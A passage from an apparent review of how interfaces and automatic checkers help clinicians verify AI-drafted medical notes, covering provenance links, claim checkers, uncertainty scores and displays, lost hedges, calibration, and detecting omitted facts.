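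If the interface shows only one sentence, a similarity search could also highlight the clinician's proposal of the thumb splint but not the retraction. Participants in the study by Parambath and colleagues said that a single location was enough for checking, but the researchers did not test whether seeing only one caused participants to miss anything.

### Testing whether the source supports the claim

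Other software, such as VeriFact by Chung and colleagues, uses similarity only to collect evidence, then uses a language model to check whether the evidence establishes the claim. VeriFact splits both the draft and the patient's record into claims or sentences. For each statement in the draft, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts from the record, with the date and type of the note each came from. The language model then labels the statement "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed" and gives a reason. "Not Supported" covers contradictions and partial support, and "Not Addressed" means that the record does not mention the matter. For the patient with the breathing tube, VeriFact labelled the septic-shock explanation "Not Supported" and cited the different reason given in the notes.

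Agreement with clinicians depends heavily on how much evidence the model is given. With the two negative labels merged, one version of the system had 72.1% agreement on claims from AI-written summaries when it used five retrieved facts and 89.3% when it used 50. A true statement can look unsupported if the search misses the relevant passage.

The benchmark for the final version contains 13,070 statements about 100 patients at a Boston hospital. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released it to other researchers in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*. Three clinicians labelled each statement. The majority decided the correct label, and other clinicians settled three-way disagreements. Fox and colleagues report that the best version of VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' label on 93.2% of statements from AI-written summaries (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%).

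Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* compares this with the highest agreement between clinicians, 88.5%, and concludes that the software is more consistent than human reviewers. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers compared VeriFact with a majority vote, which smooths out individual mistakes, and compared the clinicians with one another. The comparison also mixes units. In the 2025 preprint, VeriFact's best result, 92.7%, was for whole sentences, while the clinicians' 88.5% was for single claims. On single claims, VeriFact reached 88.8%, almost the same as the clinicians.

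When most statements are correct, a program can also reach high overall agreement while missing the errors. VeriFact labelled 27 of the 30 statements in one sample summary "Supported". If those labels are right, a program that called every statement supported would score 90% on that summary but miss the other three.

The clinicians often disagreed about which statements were unsupported. Among claims from AI-written summaries that at least one clinician had labelled "Not Supported", average agreement between pairs of clinicians was 34.0%. A two-to-one split among three clinicians counts as 33.3% agreement, so the three were rarely unanimous. For these statements, the label treated as correct when evaluating VeriFact was often one that a clinician had rejected.

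Fox and colleagues found separate evidence that AI checkers can detect false content. They tested eight checker designs on pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error, either an added or an altered fact. The checkers gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Picking out a flawed note is harder in a clinic, where there is no clean copy to compare it with. The same checkers did far worse on omissions, and VeriFact does not check for them.

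VeriFact also treats the patient's record as true. If an old note contains a wrong diagnosis that doctors later corrected, the software can retrieve that note and use it to support the mistake. It can also fail to find support for a correct statement when the information is missing from the record. On summaries written by the hospital's own doctors, who knew things that were not in the available notes, agreement was at most 79.2% for single claims, even with the negative labels merged. Chung and colleagues expect performance to fall also when a clinician adds new information to an AI draft. An interface that reran the check after every edit could therefore flag the clinician's own corrections.

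### Two studies of readers

The clearest evidence that links help people find errors comes from an early test with patients. Kambhamettu and colleagues recruited 21 people, 16 of them from a patient and family advisory council, and analysed the answers of the 20 who finished. The median age was 60. Each person answered four questions, two with links and two without, about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 hallucinations. Each question had five options, any number of which could be correct, so guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

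Participants answered these questions correctly 5 times out of 40 (12.5%) without links and 28 times out of 40 (70%) with them. Their average time fell from 2.9 minutes without links to 1.8 with them. On four other questions, about summaries that experts had already corrected, accuracy was 75% without links and 90% with them, a difference that chance could explain.

Links did not significantly change participants' confidence in their answers. People who were nearly always wrong without links felt about as sure as they did with links, so their confidence was a poor indicator of whether a summary had misled them.

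The improvement probably would not be the same size for clinicians. The researchers wrote the questions so that readers had to notice a conflict between the summary and the note, which gave them a reason to look in the right place. A doctor reading a draft has no such prompt. Doctors also understand medical shorthand that many patients do not, so they might find more of the errors without links and benefit less from the links.

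Parambath and colleagues tested their interface with 46 medical students, residents and senior doctors in video calls of about 30 minutes. The calls took place between November 2023 and January 2024, but the paper did not appear until September 2026. Participants read AI-generated summaries of two invented patient charts, one about an ankle injury and one covering several years of outpatient care. Clicking a summary sentence opened the original note beside it, scrolled to the matching sentence and highlighted it.

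Participants gave the interface an average of 86.25 on the System Usability Scale, an ease-of-use questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. They said finding the exact line saved them from scrolling through whole notes. They also liked that the interface had no permanent citation marks or confidence scores, which would have interrupted their reading.

This shows that clinicians found the links convenient, but not that the links improved safety. The study did not measure how many errors participants caught, how accurately they checked statements or how long checking took. It also had no comparison group using ordinary document links, and the researchers had revised the summaries beforehand using clinicians' feedback. At least one author is affiliated with Abstractive Health, a New York company.

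### What companies say they link

Commercial scribes already link notes to their sources, but the sources covered vary by product. According to *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*, a clinician using Abridge's scribe can highlight any text in the note to see the matching part of the transcript, then play the original audio. The audio matters because if the scribe mishears a drug name, the transcript will contain the same error as the note and appear to confirm it. Abridge also says its links cover all the data the scribe uses, which can include information from earlier visits.

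Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells HealthScribe, a service for companies that build their own clinical software. AWS says every sentence in HealthScribe's summaries comes with references to parts of the transcript. It recommends that customers show these references to clinicians, but the customer designs the screen. AWS (2025) warns that the references may be inaccurate because an AI system generates them too. That document, which covers the November 2023 version, gives accuracy figures for transcription and summaries but not for the references.

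Microsoft describes a narrower feature in Dragon Copilot, a "Summarize evidence" command for diagnoses in the assessment and plan. Microsoft says the command refers to evidence in the transcript and the draft note. The draft is a poor source for checking its own diagnoses, because if the scribe had invented an examination finding, the command could cite that finding as support.

Hospitals are also building their own tools. Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero* describes an assistant that searches a patient's notes, images and scanned documents and links its answers to the data it used. Penn Medicine was still testing the assistant in January 2026.

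Links to a transcript or recording stop working once the hospital or vendor deletes it, which happened after 30 days in the Hawaiian pilot.

Some developers combine links with automatic checks. HIT Consultant reports that in Abridge's internal tests on more than 10,000 consultations, the company's checker caught 97% of unsupported statements, compared with 82% for the general-purpose model GPT-4o. A hospital would also need to know how often the checker flags correct statements. Stanford's MedAgentBrief checks each discharge summary for hallucinations before emailing it to the doctor. In a ten-week pilot with 11 hospital doctors, the time saved was small and not statistically significant, according to epocrates. The doctors could ignore the drafts, so the pilot does not show how long they spent checking them.

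### When clinicians follow a link

A link can help reveal an error only if someone opens it. According to Abridge's instructions, the clinician starts by highlighting the text they want to verify. In the study by Parambath and colleagues, participants checked only some of the statements, mainly those that seemed important, unexpected or likely to affect a decision. But many errors look normal. For example, the halved paracetamol dose in the census of commercial scribes was still an ordinary dose, so a reader who didn't know the patient would have little reason to click on it.

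This objection is serious, but it applies only to checks that begin with doubt. A clinician who opens the source for every allergy and every dose will find some errors that looked plausible. Links make this habit easier and so perhaps more common, although neither study measured this effect. Only three of the patients in the Traceable Text study reported following every link when they read their own notes, even though they had no other patients waiting.

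Links could also lead people to check less. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link may make a claim seem better supported than it is, and that readers who can jump to individual passages may stop reading the whole source. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* points out that a genuine citation can still be irrelevant or insufficient for the claim beside it.

Automatic checkers can test every statement, not just those that make a clinician suspicious. But even a fairly accurate checker would raise many false alarms. The notes that Asgari and colleagues audited had about 29 sentences each, with roughly four hallucinated sentences for every ten notes. A checker that caught all of those but wrongly flagged 7% of the other sentences would produce about two false alarms per note, or nearly five for every real hallucination. Clinicians could dismiss false alarms more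 quickly if each flag linked to the relevant source passage.

Another option is to show the source passage automatically beside each dose, allergy and examination finding. Neither study tested this, and it would take up screen space, but it would show the evidence even to clinicians who had no doubts about the draft.

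## Uncertainty and how to display it

An uncertainty marker helps a clinician only if it makes clear what is uncertain. "Possible pneumonia" in a draft note usually means that the doctor was unsure of the diagnosis. If the software added "possible" because its own evidence was weak, the note may record a doubt the doctor didn't have.

### Four kinds of doubt

*Clinical uncertainty* is doubt about the patient's condition. Clinicians express it with hedges such as "possible", "likely" or "cannot exclude", and it belongs in the note. A colleague may order a scan after reading "possible pneumonia" but go straight to antibiotics after reading "pneumonia".

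*Model uncertainty* is an estimate of how likely the AI's output is to be wrong. It describes the software, so it does not belong in the patient's history. It can be low when the doctor's uncertainty about the diagnosis is high, and vice versa. For example, if the doctor clearly says "it could be pneumonia", the AI is almost certainly right to write "possible pneumonia".

Uncertainty about what someone said arises in the recording or speech recognition, before the language model receives the transcript. If the model receives only the transcript, it has no indication that a drug name was barely audible, so its uncertainty score may be low. Information can also be missing from the source, for example because nobody mentioned allergies, and a better model cannot recover it.

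| Kind of doubt | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical uncertainty | The doctor suspects pneumonia but has no scan yet | A test, or waiting |
| Model uncertainty | The software may have attached a dose to the wrong drug | Reading the source |
| Doubt about what someone said | The recording could contain either of two drug names | The audio, or the clinician's memory |
| Silent source | Nobody asked about allergies | Asking the patient, or another record |

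### When "possible" disappears

Language models often change how certain clinical findings sound when they rewrite a document. Du, Lu and Qu (2026) measured this in *Possible or Definite?* with 1,200 passages and reports from hospital records. A rule-based program found 9,184 findings whose wording showed how certain the writer was and sorted them into five levels: absent ("no evidence of"), probable ("likely"), possible ("may represent"), indeterminate ("unclear"), and findings that someone only planned to check for ("rule out").

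Three language models then summarised each document for a colleague taking over the patient's care, and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. The models kept the original level of certainty for only 34% to 46% of the findings that remained in the new text. They turned 38% to 45% into definite statements by dropping the qualifying words, and made about 1% to 2% sound less certain.

A more careful prompt, which told the models to keep hedged statements hedged and to add no diagnoses, raised the best result to 62.5%, but the models still stated about a quarter of the findings as definite. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified 78.4% of 500 phrases correctly when asked directly how certain each one was. This suggests that the models lose hedges more because they shorten and smooth the text than because they misunderstand it. A standard automatic measure of text quality was around 82%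 under every condition, so a developer relying on it would not have noticed the problem.

The plain-language versions preserved certainty less well than the summaries did, and patients can rarely check the evidence themselves. Similarly, *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports that when older models answered patients' questions about scan reports, questions about diagnostic confidence were among those they most often got wrong.

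The results do not show exactly how often "possible" becomes definite. More than a third of the 9,184 findings were plain denials such as "no pneumonia", and the main figures pool these with the hedged ones. Two reviewers also found that the program had extracted only 82% of a sample correctly. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A more recent experiment found almost no hardening of this kind but exposed a different problem. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) took a set of hospital records and added to each a hedged diagnosis that it did not otherwise mention. The language model Gemma 4 then summarised each hospital stay, once with the added diagnosis and once without. The diagnosis carried over into 24.6% of summaries when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and into 16.1% when it does not. It almost always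 remained "possible", and at most 0.6% of the summaries stated it as confirmed.

The two studies used different models, tasks and scoring methods, so each study's findings could be correct for the systems it tested. A hospital would need to measure how often its own software drops hedges.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues also shows that a hedged diagnosis can mislead even when the summary keeps the hedge. A doctor on the team reviewed 24 of the added diagnoses and judged 14 to be unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the doctor thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. Calling a diagnosis "possible" does not provide support for it, so a hedged diagnosis needs a provenance link as much as a definite one does.

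### How clinicians edit hedges

Clinicians make some statements more certain and others less certain when they edit AI drafts. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 sections of drafts from two commercial AI scribes with the final notes. In the passages that clinicians reworded, they added hedging to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all of it from 3,135. Overall, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 became more certain. The most common swap, from "likely" to "possibly", occurred 71 times.

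These results fit the idea that drafts sound too sure. In earlier interviews, clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine" than the drafts did, and phrases such as "low suspicion" offered them some legal protection.

But the counts are weaker evidence than they appear. The reworded passages also grew from an average of 3.8 words per section to about 5.5. By the study's figures, hedges per 100 words hardly changed, from about 2.9 to 3.0. The researchers' list of 536 hedging terms also includes "or" and "if", which appear in eight of the ten most common swaps and often have nothing to do with a diagnosis.

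The researchers compared drafts with final notes, not with what the doctor had said, so they couldn't tell whether a clinician who changed "likely" to "possibly" was restoring the doctor's original words or had reconsidered after the visit. An interface could help by showing the spoken words beside any diagnosis whose certainty has changed. Similarly, Fox and colleagues instructed one of their AI checkers to flag a note that presupposes a diagnosis the doctor was still evaluating.

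### Four ways to estimate model uncertainty

**Token probability.** A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software can record the probability of the token the model produced. Programs usually store the natural logarithm of this probability, which is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls further below 0 as the token becomes less likely.

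Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned these values into a score for each word:

score = 1 − exp(mean log probability)

Suppose a drug name consists of three tokens with log probabilities of −0.05, −1.2 and −0.3, which correspond to probabilities of roughly 0.95, 0.30 and 0.74. The mean log probability is −0.517. Since exp(−0.517) is about 0.60, the word's uncertainty score is about 0.40. The middle token alone would have scored 0.70, so averaging hides some of the uncertainty.

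A score of 0.40 measures how predictable the wording was. It does not mean that the drug name has a 40% chance of being wrong. A model might divide its probability between "hypertension" and "high blood pressure", which would make each look uncertain even though they mean the same thing. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that correctly calls Marie Curie a physicist, in which "physicist" gets a moderate uncertainty score because other words could easily have appeared in its place.

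**Stated confidence.** The software can prompt the model to give a numerical confidence rating with its answer. This works even when the vendor does not provide access to token probabilities. But the rating is generated text, and it may not match those probabilities. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave models medical exam questions with the correct answer removed. Llama 3's stated confidence averaged 97%, while the probabilities it assigned to its chosen answers averaged 28%.

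**Agreement across repeated answers.** The software can run the same request several times, with some randomness, and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues generated 20 extra answers to each question and used another model to compare them with every claim in the original answer. They then calculated:

uncertainty = contradicting answers / (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

If 12 answers support a claim, three contradict it and five do not mention it, the uncertainty is 3/15, or 0.20. Leaving out the answers that do not mention the claim could hide errors in a clinical note. Suppose a scribe invents an allergy, and of 20 further drafts, one repeats it and 19 do not mention allergies. The formula gives an uncertainty of 0, although the 19 omissions are a reason to doubt the allergy.

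**Disagreement between models.** Software can run several models on the same input and mark where they disagree. Karbalaie and colleagues tested this on speech recognition, where disagreement gives a measure of doubt about what someone said. They ran eight systems on 50 recordings of medical talks, and one person corrected the transcripts. Words were wrong 0.6% of the time when seven or eight systems agreed on them, compared with 56.3% when three or fewer agreed.

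Marking every word on which six or fewer systems agreed would have caught 93.7% of the errors. It would also have marked 28.6% of all words, and only about a fifth of the marked words were wrong. In a typical ten-minute recording, the reader would see roughly 450 marks. Marking only the words on which three or fewer systems agreed would cut this to about 40 but, by the study's figures, would catch only about a quarter of the errors. The recordings were prepared talks by one speaker, so the systems would probably disagree more often about a real consultation, with interruptions and background noise.

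### Which estimate works best

Zhang and colleagues compared several uncertainty estimates on general-knowledge questions using AUROC, the probability that a wrong statement gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. For one model, a measure based on token probabilities scored 0.60, the model's stated confidence scored 0.59, and a method based on repeated answers scored 0.81.

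This comparison favours the repeated-answer method, because the researchers counted a statement as wrong when most of the repeated answers that addressed it contradicted it. They also had people judge 2,000 statements, of which 18.6% were wrong. Withholding the most uncertain fifth lowered the error rate among the rest to 15.2% with the token measure, 16.1% with repeated answers and 16.4% with stated confidence. All three improvements were small, and the ranking differed from the first comparison. The repeated-answer method was at a disadvantage in this second test because it gave every statement in an answer the same score.

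The researchers' own method reduced the error rate to 10.5%. It trains a small additional network to estimate uncertainty from the model's internal activity. A hospital that rents a commercial model over the internet usually can't access that activity, so it would depend on the vendor to build such a feature.

### Calibration and its limits

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches the share of outputs that turn out to be correct. Among statements with a confidence of 90%, for example, 90% should be right. As a formula, for every confidence level *p*:

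P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*

Researchers often summarise calibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the outputs into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *n*) × |accuracy_*b* − confidence_*b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of outputs in group *b*, and *n* is the total. Suppose one group of 60 statements has an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and another group of 40 has an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

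Models differ greatly in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 answered 82.8% correctly and stated an average confidence of 80.9%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04. GPT-4o answered 78.4% correctly but stated an average confidence of 90.9%. Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered about half correctly but stated an average confidence of 98.7%.

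GPT-5 was well calibrated on the ordinary questions, but not after the researchers replaced the correct option with "insufficient information". It chose the new option only 19.2% of the time, and its average confidence fell to 69.1%, which was still far too high. GPT-4o, whose confidence had been less accurate on the ordinary questions, chose the new option twice as often (38.2%). A vendor's calibration figures from questions that have answers therefore give little idea of how its software will behave when the source lacks the needed information.

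A calibrated score can also be useless for finding errors. If a model is right 83% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 83%, its ECE is zero, but the score does not help a clinician decide which answers to check.

Errors that recur in every output are the hardest to catch. Repeating a question or comparing models reveals an error only when the outputs differ, and token probabilities reveal one only when the model also gave another word substantial probability. If the transcript contains the wrong drug, an AI scribe could write 20 drafts from it that all name that drug. Asking the model how confident it is probably won't help, because its answer relies on the same transcript.

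Both studies of disagreement found errors that disagreement did not reveal. In the experiment with eight speech recognisers, all eight agreed on the same wrong word in 78 of 4,914 errors (1.6%). That share may be higher in a clinic, since the recordings were clear and the person correcting the transcripts sometimes consulted the version most of the systems agreed on. Among the claims that Zhang and colleagues rated least uncertain by comparing repeated answers, people judged 5.8% to be wrong.

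### Showing a score

Even a good estimate can affect readers in ways its designers did not intend. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three displays with 192 American adults who did not work in medicine. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of AI-written answers, four of which were right and four wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

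One group of 48 saw the answer without any uncertainty information. A second saw a single score for the whole answer, shown as a red bar. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into reasoning steps, each with its own score. The fourth saw red shading behind individual words, darker for higher uncertainty. This group could hover over a word to see its exact value and set a threshold so that only words above it stayed highlighted.

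| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Highlighting words made people more likely to agree with the AI. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the AI was right, and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. Since half of the AI's answers were wrong, the benefit and the harm roughly cancelled out. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

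Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that warnings make readers more trusting because word-level scores reassure them about the details. Much of a fluent answer is predictable and so gets little or no shading, which readers may take as a sign that most of it is sound. Some participants said the red words showed them where to check, while others called them "visual noise".

The step-by-step scores did not raise agreement, but they reduced outside checking. Participants who saw the scores opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without scores, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The researchers think people used the diagram instead of checking. If clinicians reacted the same way, adding confidence scores to a draft could make them less likely to follow its provenance links.

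The single score and the step-by-step scores both made people less sure of their own answers, but not more accurate. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) similarly reports that showing the uncertainty in a forecast lowered users' confidence in their decisions. Their confidence was unrelated to how well they performed the task, so a display that makes users more hesitant does not necessarily make them more careful.

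Villavicencio and colleagues did not test clinicians reviewing notes, who have medical training, often remember the visit, and have a source to compare with the draft. The displays also differed in layout and in how the software calculated the scores, so the level of detail alone may not explain the results. The researchers did not recalibrate all the scores, and the AI answers came from GPT-4o mini, an older model. The rise in agreement was modest, and the confidence intervals for the two groups overlap. The results are still a good reason to test a display on clinicians before assuming it will make them more careful.

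### Colours, thresholds and wording

Each design choice in such a display can mislead readers. Red shading could mean that a word is wrong, dangerous or merely unusual, and some colour-blind readers will not see it clearly. A value that appears on hovering looks precise, but several participants said they did not know how the software had calculated it.

A threshold reduces clutter by hiding lower scores. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.50 would leave the drug name unmarked because its score is 0.40, even though one of its tokens scored 0.70. If readers can move the threshold, a busy clinician may raise it until few marks are left.

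A single confidence score for a whole note takes up little space but does not show the clinician where to look. One wrong dose in a page of correct text might barely change it. A score for each claim is more useful because it shows the clinician which claims to check against their sources.

Words can convey uncertainty more clearly than numbers. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while the more impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. But software that drafts clinical notes should keep such wording out of the note itself. If it writes "possible pneumonia" to mark its output as uncertain, the next reader will take the phrase as a doctor's opinion.

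A comment beside the draft avoids this confusion. It can also give the reason for the doubt, such as "drug name unclear in recording", which a score such as "72% confidence" does not. The comment should disappear from the final note only after the clinician has dealt with it.

### Directing attention without a score

Designers can also choose what needs checking without estimating the model's uncertainty. *EndoExtract* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) does this for ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Research assistants normally copy findings from these reports into spreadsheets. EndoExtract uses a language model to fill in the spreadsheet instead. A person must review five fields that require interpretation, such as the type of endometriosis, but does not have to review the more than 150 numeric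 fields.

For the five fields, the software highlights the supporting passages in the original report. Li and colleagues left out detailed confidence scores because users would have had to keep judging how uncertain the model was.

Always requiring review of a field has an advantage over relying on scores, because a person will see the field even when the model is confidently wrong. The rule is also easy to explain to users and does not need recalibrating whenever the vendor changes the model.

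EndoExtract's weakness is how the team chose the fields. They observed two research assistants, who trusted numbers and doubted interpretive text. This is evidence of what users worry about, not of where the software makes mistakes. Treating numbers as safer than text could be dangerous in a visit note, where doses are numbers and drug errors are among the most common errors, according to the census of commercial scribes. A rule based on the consequences of an error would require review of every dose, allergy and new diagnosis, whether written as a number or as text.

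The evaluation was also very small. Four experts attended a workshop, and Li and colleagues did not measure how many errors anyone caught. One participant who tried the software said highlighted passages made interpretive fields easier to check and allowed some skimming. Numbers still took effort to check, because the reader had to work out what each one referred to in the report. The main worries about adoption included false reassurance, which might lead people to skim too much.

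Under mandatory review, a clinician who confirms the same correct fields on every note may eventually stop reading them. Keeping the list of required fields short should help, and the interface could then use scores to add an occasional mark elsewhere in the note. This combination seems sensible, but neither EndoExtract nor the experiment on highlighting tested it.

### Leaving a field blank

When the source has no information for a field, the software can leave it blank. The EndoExtract participant preferred a blank to an unsupported value and saw it as an honest sign that the evidence was missing. They also wanted the software to mark empty fields so that users would not have to search for them.

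Many systems give an answer even when they lack the information to support it. The scribes in the census filled gaps with invented names and dates, and GPT-5 usually chose a wrong exam answer over "insufficient information". In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complains, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Doctors in the study worried that constant answers create an impression of certainty when they themselves would still be considering several possibilities.

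A blank field could mean that nobody raised the subject, that the answer was inaudible, or that the software failed to find it. A blank under "Allergies" is particularly risky because a colleague may read it as "none". A short label such as "not discussed" or "answer inaudible" prevents that mistake and shows the clinician what to follow up.

Labels that explain a blank field can also be wrong. If the patient mentioned an allergy and the AI scribe missed it, "not discussed" is false. "No allergy information found in transcript" is safer because it describes only the result of the search. Developers also need to count how often the scribe leaves a field blank when the answer was available, since too many blanks would leave clinicians to type the information themselves.

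### What unmarked text means

Marking some statements affects how people read the others. A clinician who sees three red sentences in a note may assume that the software has checked the rest and found them correct.

That assumption is partly reasonable if the marks come from a well-tested checker. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for medical summaries. A language model rates each sentence five times as supported (scored 1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the software flags the sentence if its average score is at or below a threshold.

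The team sets the threshold using documents whose errors are already labelled. They choose the one that produces the fewest flags while satisfying this condition:

(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × *R* + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Here *n* is the number of labelled documents, *R* is the share of them with at least one unsupported sentence that the software did not flag, and α is the highest acceptable risk, which was 0.15 in the main tests. With 99 documents, the condition allows missed errors in at most 14. The added term makes the condition slightly stricter to account for the limited sample.

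Across five document types, the checker flagged 8% to 24% of sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Between 5.7% and 12.8% of documents contained at least one unsupported sentence that the checker missed.

In notes written from conversations between doctors and patients, 4.4% of all sentences were unsupported. By the study's figures, the rate among unflagged sentences was only about 0.6%. But each note had more than 20 unflagged sentences, so about one note in eight still contained an unflagged error. A clinician could reasonably feel reassured about a single unflagged sentence but would be wrong to assume the whole note was free of errors.

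The 15% limit is also an average over documents similar to those used to set the threshold. It does not apply to each patient or specialty separately, and a different scribe would need a new threshold. GPT-5's labels determined what counted as an error in these tests. On 46 documents that clinicians labelled, the checker flagged 88% of the sentences they considered unsupported.

The checker compares the summary only with the transcript, so it will probably not flag a misheard drug name that the summary repeats. For unmarked text, the label "no conflict found with the transcript" would be more accurate than a green tick.

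## Showing what a draft has left out

Provenance links, uncertainty scores and warning colours all attach to words in the draft. If a scribe leaves out a patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, there are no words to link or highlight. Every remaining sentence can be correct and correctly linked, so the note looks as though it has passed every check.

To find omissions, software has to start from the source and look for facts missing from the draft. It also has to identify which omissions matter, because much of what people say in a consultation does not belong in the note.

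*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* concludes that missing information is the main problem with AI chart summaries and is harder to detect than hallucinations. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians in that evaluation flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations across 147 summaries. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) suggests that automation bias may make clinicians less likely to notice an omission than a visible error. This is plausible, but not all the evidence supports it. In an experiment cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions planted in drafted messages to patients, and roughly the same share of factual errors.

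### When a missing fact counts as an omission

An *omission* is a clinically relevant fact that the source establishes but the draft does not record. Identifying one requires judging whether the fact belongs in the note and whether the draft already contains it.

A good clinician leaves much of the conversation out of the note, such as a patient's remark that they have no further questions. Fox and colleagues wrote a rubric for grading how much a missing fact matters. A fact is critical if the next clinician might act differently without it, or if losing it removes a safeguard such as an allergy warning. It is supporting if its loss only weakens the record, and peripheral otherwise. The absence of a symptom can also be critical. If a doctor treats chest pain as a muscle problem because the patient denies heart symptoms, the note should include that denial.

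Two AI models that graded the same 171 details without the rubric agreed barely more than chance would predict (0.177, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.662 with the rubric, but that test used a different pair of models and a larger set of details, so the rubric may not explain the whole gain.

When a draft puts a fact under the wrong heading, such as an allergy recorded among the symptoms, the software should show where the fact is and where it belongs instead of reporting it as missing.

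Facts that a note would normally state twice raise a similar problem. If the examination section leaves out a finding but the doctor's assessment further down refers to it, the note still contains the finding, though a reader has to go through the whole note to learn of it. A note can also omit part of a fact, for example by recording that a patient takes furosemide without giving the dose.

The definition excludes facts that never reached the source. If a doctor examines a patient's abdomen without saying the findings aloud, and the scribe has only the recording, their absence from the note does not count as an omission. The note is still incomplete, but comparing it with the transcript will not show what is missing.

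### Building notes with a known gap

To test whether AI checkers can find omissions, researchers need notes known to lack a particular fact. Fox and colleagues built such notes for the companion study to their census of commercial scribes. They could not assume clinicians' own notes were complete, because those notes also differed from their transcripts.

A language model first listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and further model calls audited the list. In a check on 27 consultations that the team had scripted, this process recovered 646 of the 650 facts the scriptwriters had listed by hand. Models then used each list to repair the clinician's note, and the repaired note became the "clean" version.

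Next, the researchers deleted each chosen fact everywhere the clean note stated it. This was difficult because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Models from two companies checked whether each fact was gone and whether the note still read naturally. Of 126 attempts to completely remove a fact, only 71 passed.

The main test set also included pairs from an earlier version of the benchmark. It had 293 pairs in which one note lacked a fact and 202 in which one note contained an added or altered fact. Among the omission pairs, the fact was completely absent in 150, partly present in 86, and stated elsewhere in the note in 57.

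The eight checker designs differed in whether the instructions mentioned missing information, whether the model gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. The checkers rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%.

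Without a clean copy for comparison, none of the designs that gave a score flagged notes with omissions significantly more often than clean notes. The designs that used a yes-or-no question about missing information flagged 40% to 42% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of clean notes.

Fox and colleagues think the checkers fail because the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no passage to examine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found a similar weakness outside medicine, even when models had both the original document and the shortened one. Fox and colleagues report that models regained much of the lost performance when visible markers showed where text had been removed. Such markers can't help with a clinical note, because placing one requires knowing where the gap is.

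Better models may narrow the gap. Most of the checkers in the companion study answered without reasoning first. On a smaller set of pairs, letting one of them reason before answering raised its omission result from 0.57 to 0.67. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from another company, reached 0.68 on the full set with a single scored answer, but it still did far better on added and altered facts (0.96).

### Checking one fact at a time

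Two methods did better by breaking the search for omissions into specific questions. In Fox and colleagues' pipeline, a model lists about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another step removes weak or duplicate entries and grades the rest by severity. A model then checks the note for each remaining fact, and the software flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The pipeline caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones.

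The other method uses a single prompt, written by a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that score best. The prompt instructs the model to list the transcript's facts, check the note for each one and then score the note out of 10. Any score below 10 counts as a flag. When the model had time to reason, this method caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones.

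The single prompt costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. But it returns only a score, so the clinician would have to reread the whole note against the transcript to find what is missing. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, grades its severity and quotes the transcript. A clinician who sees "clindamycin allergy not found in note" can decide in seconds whether to add it.

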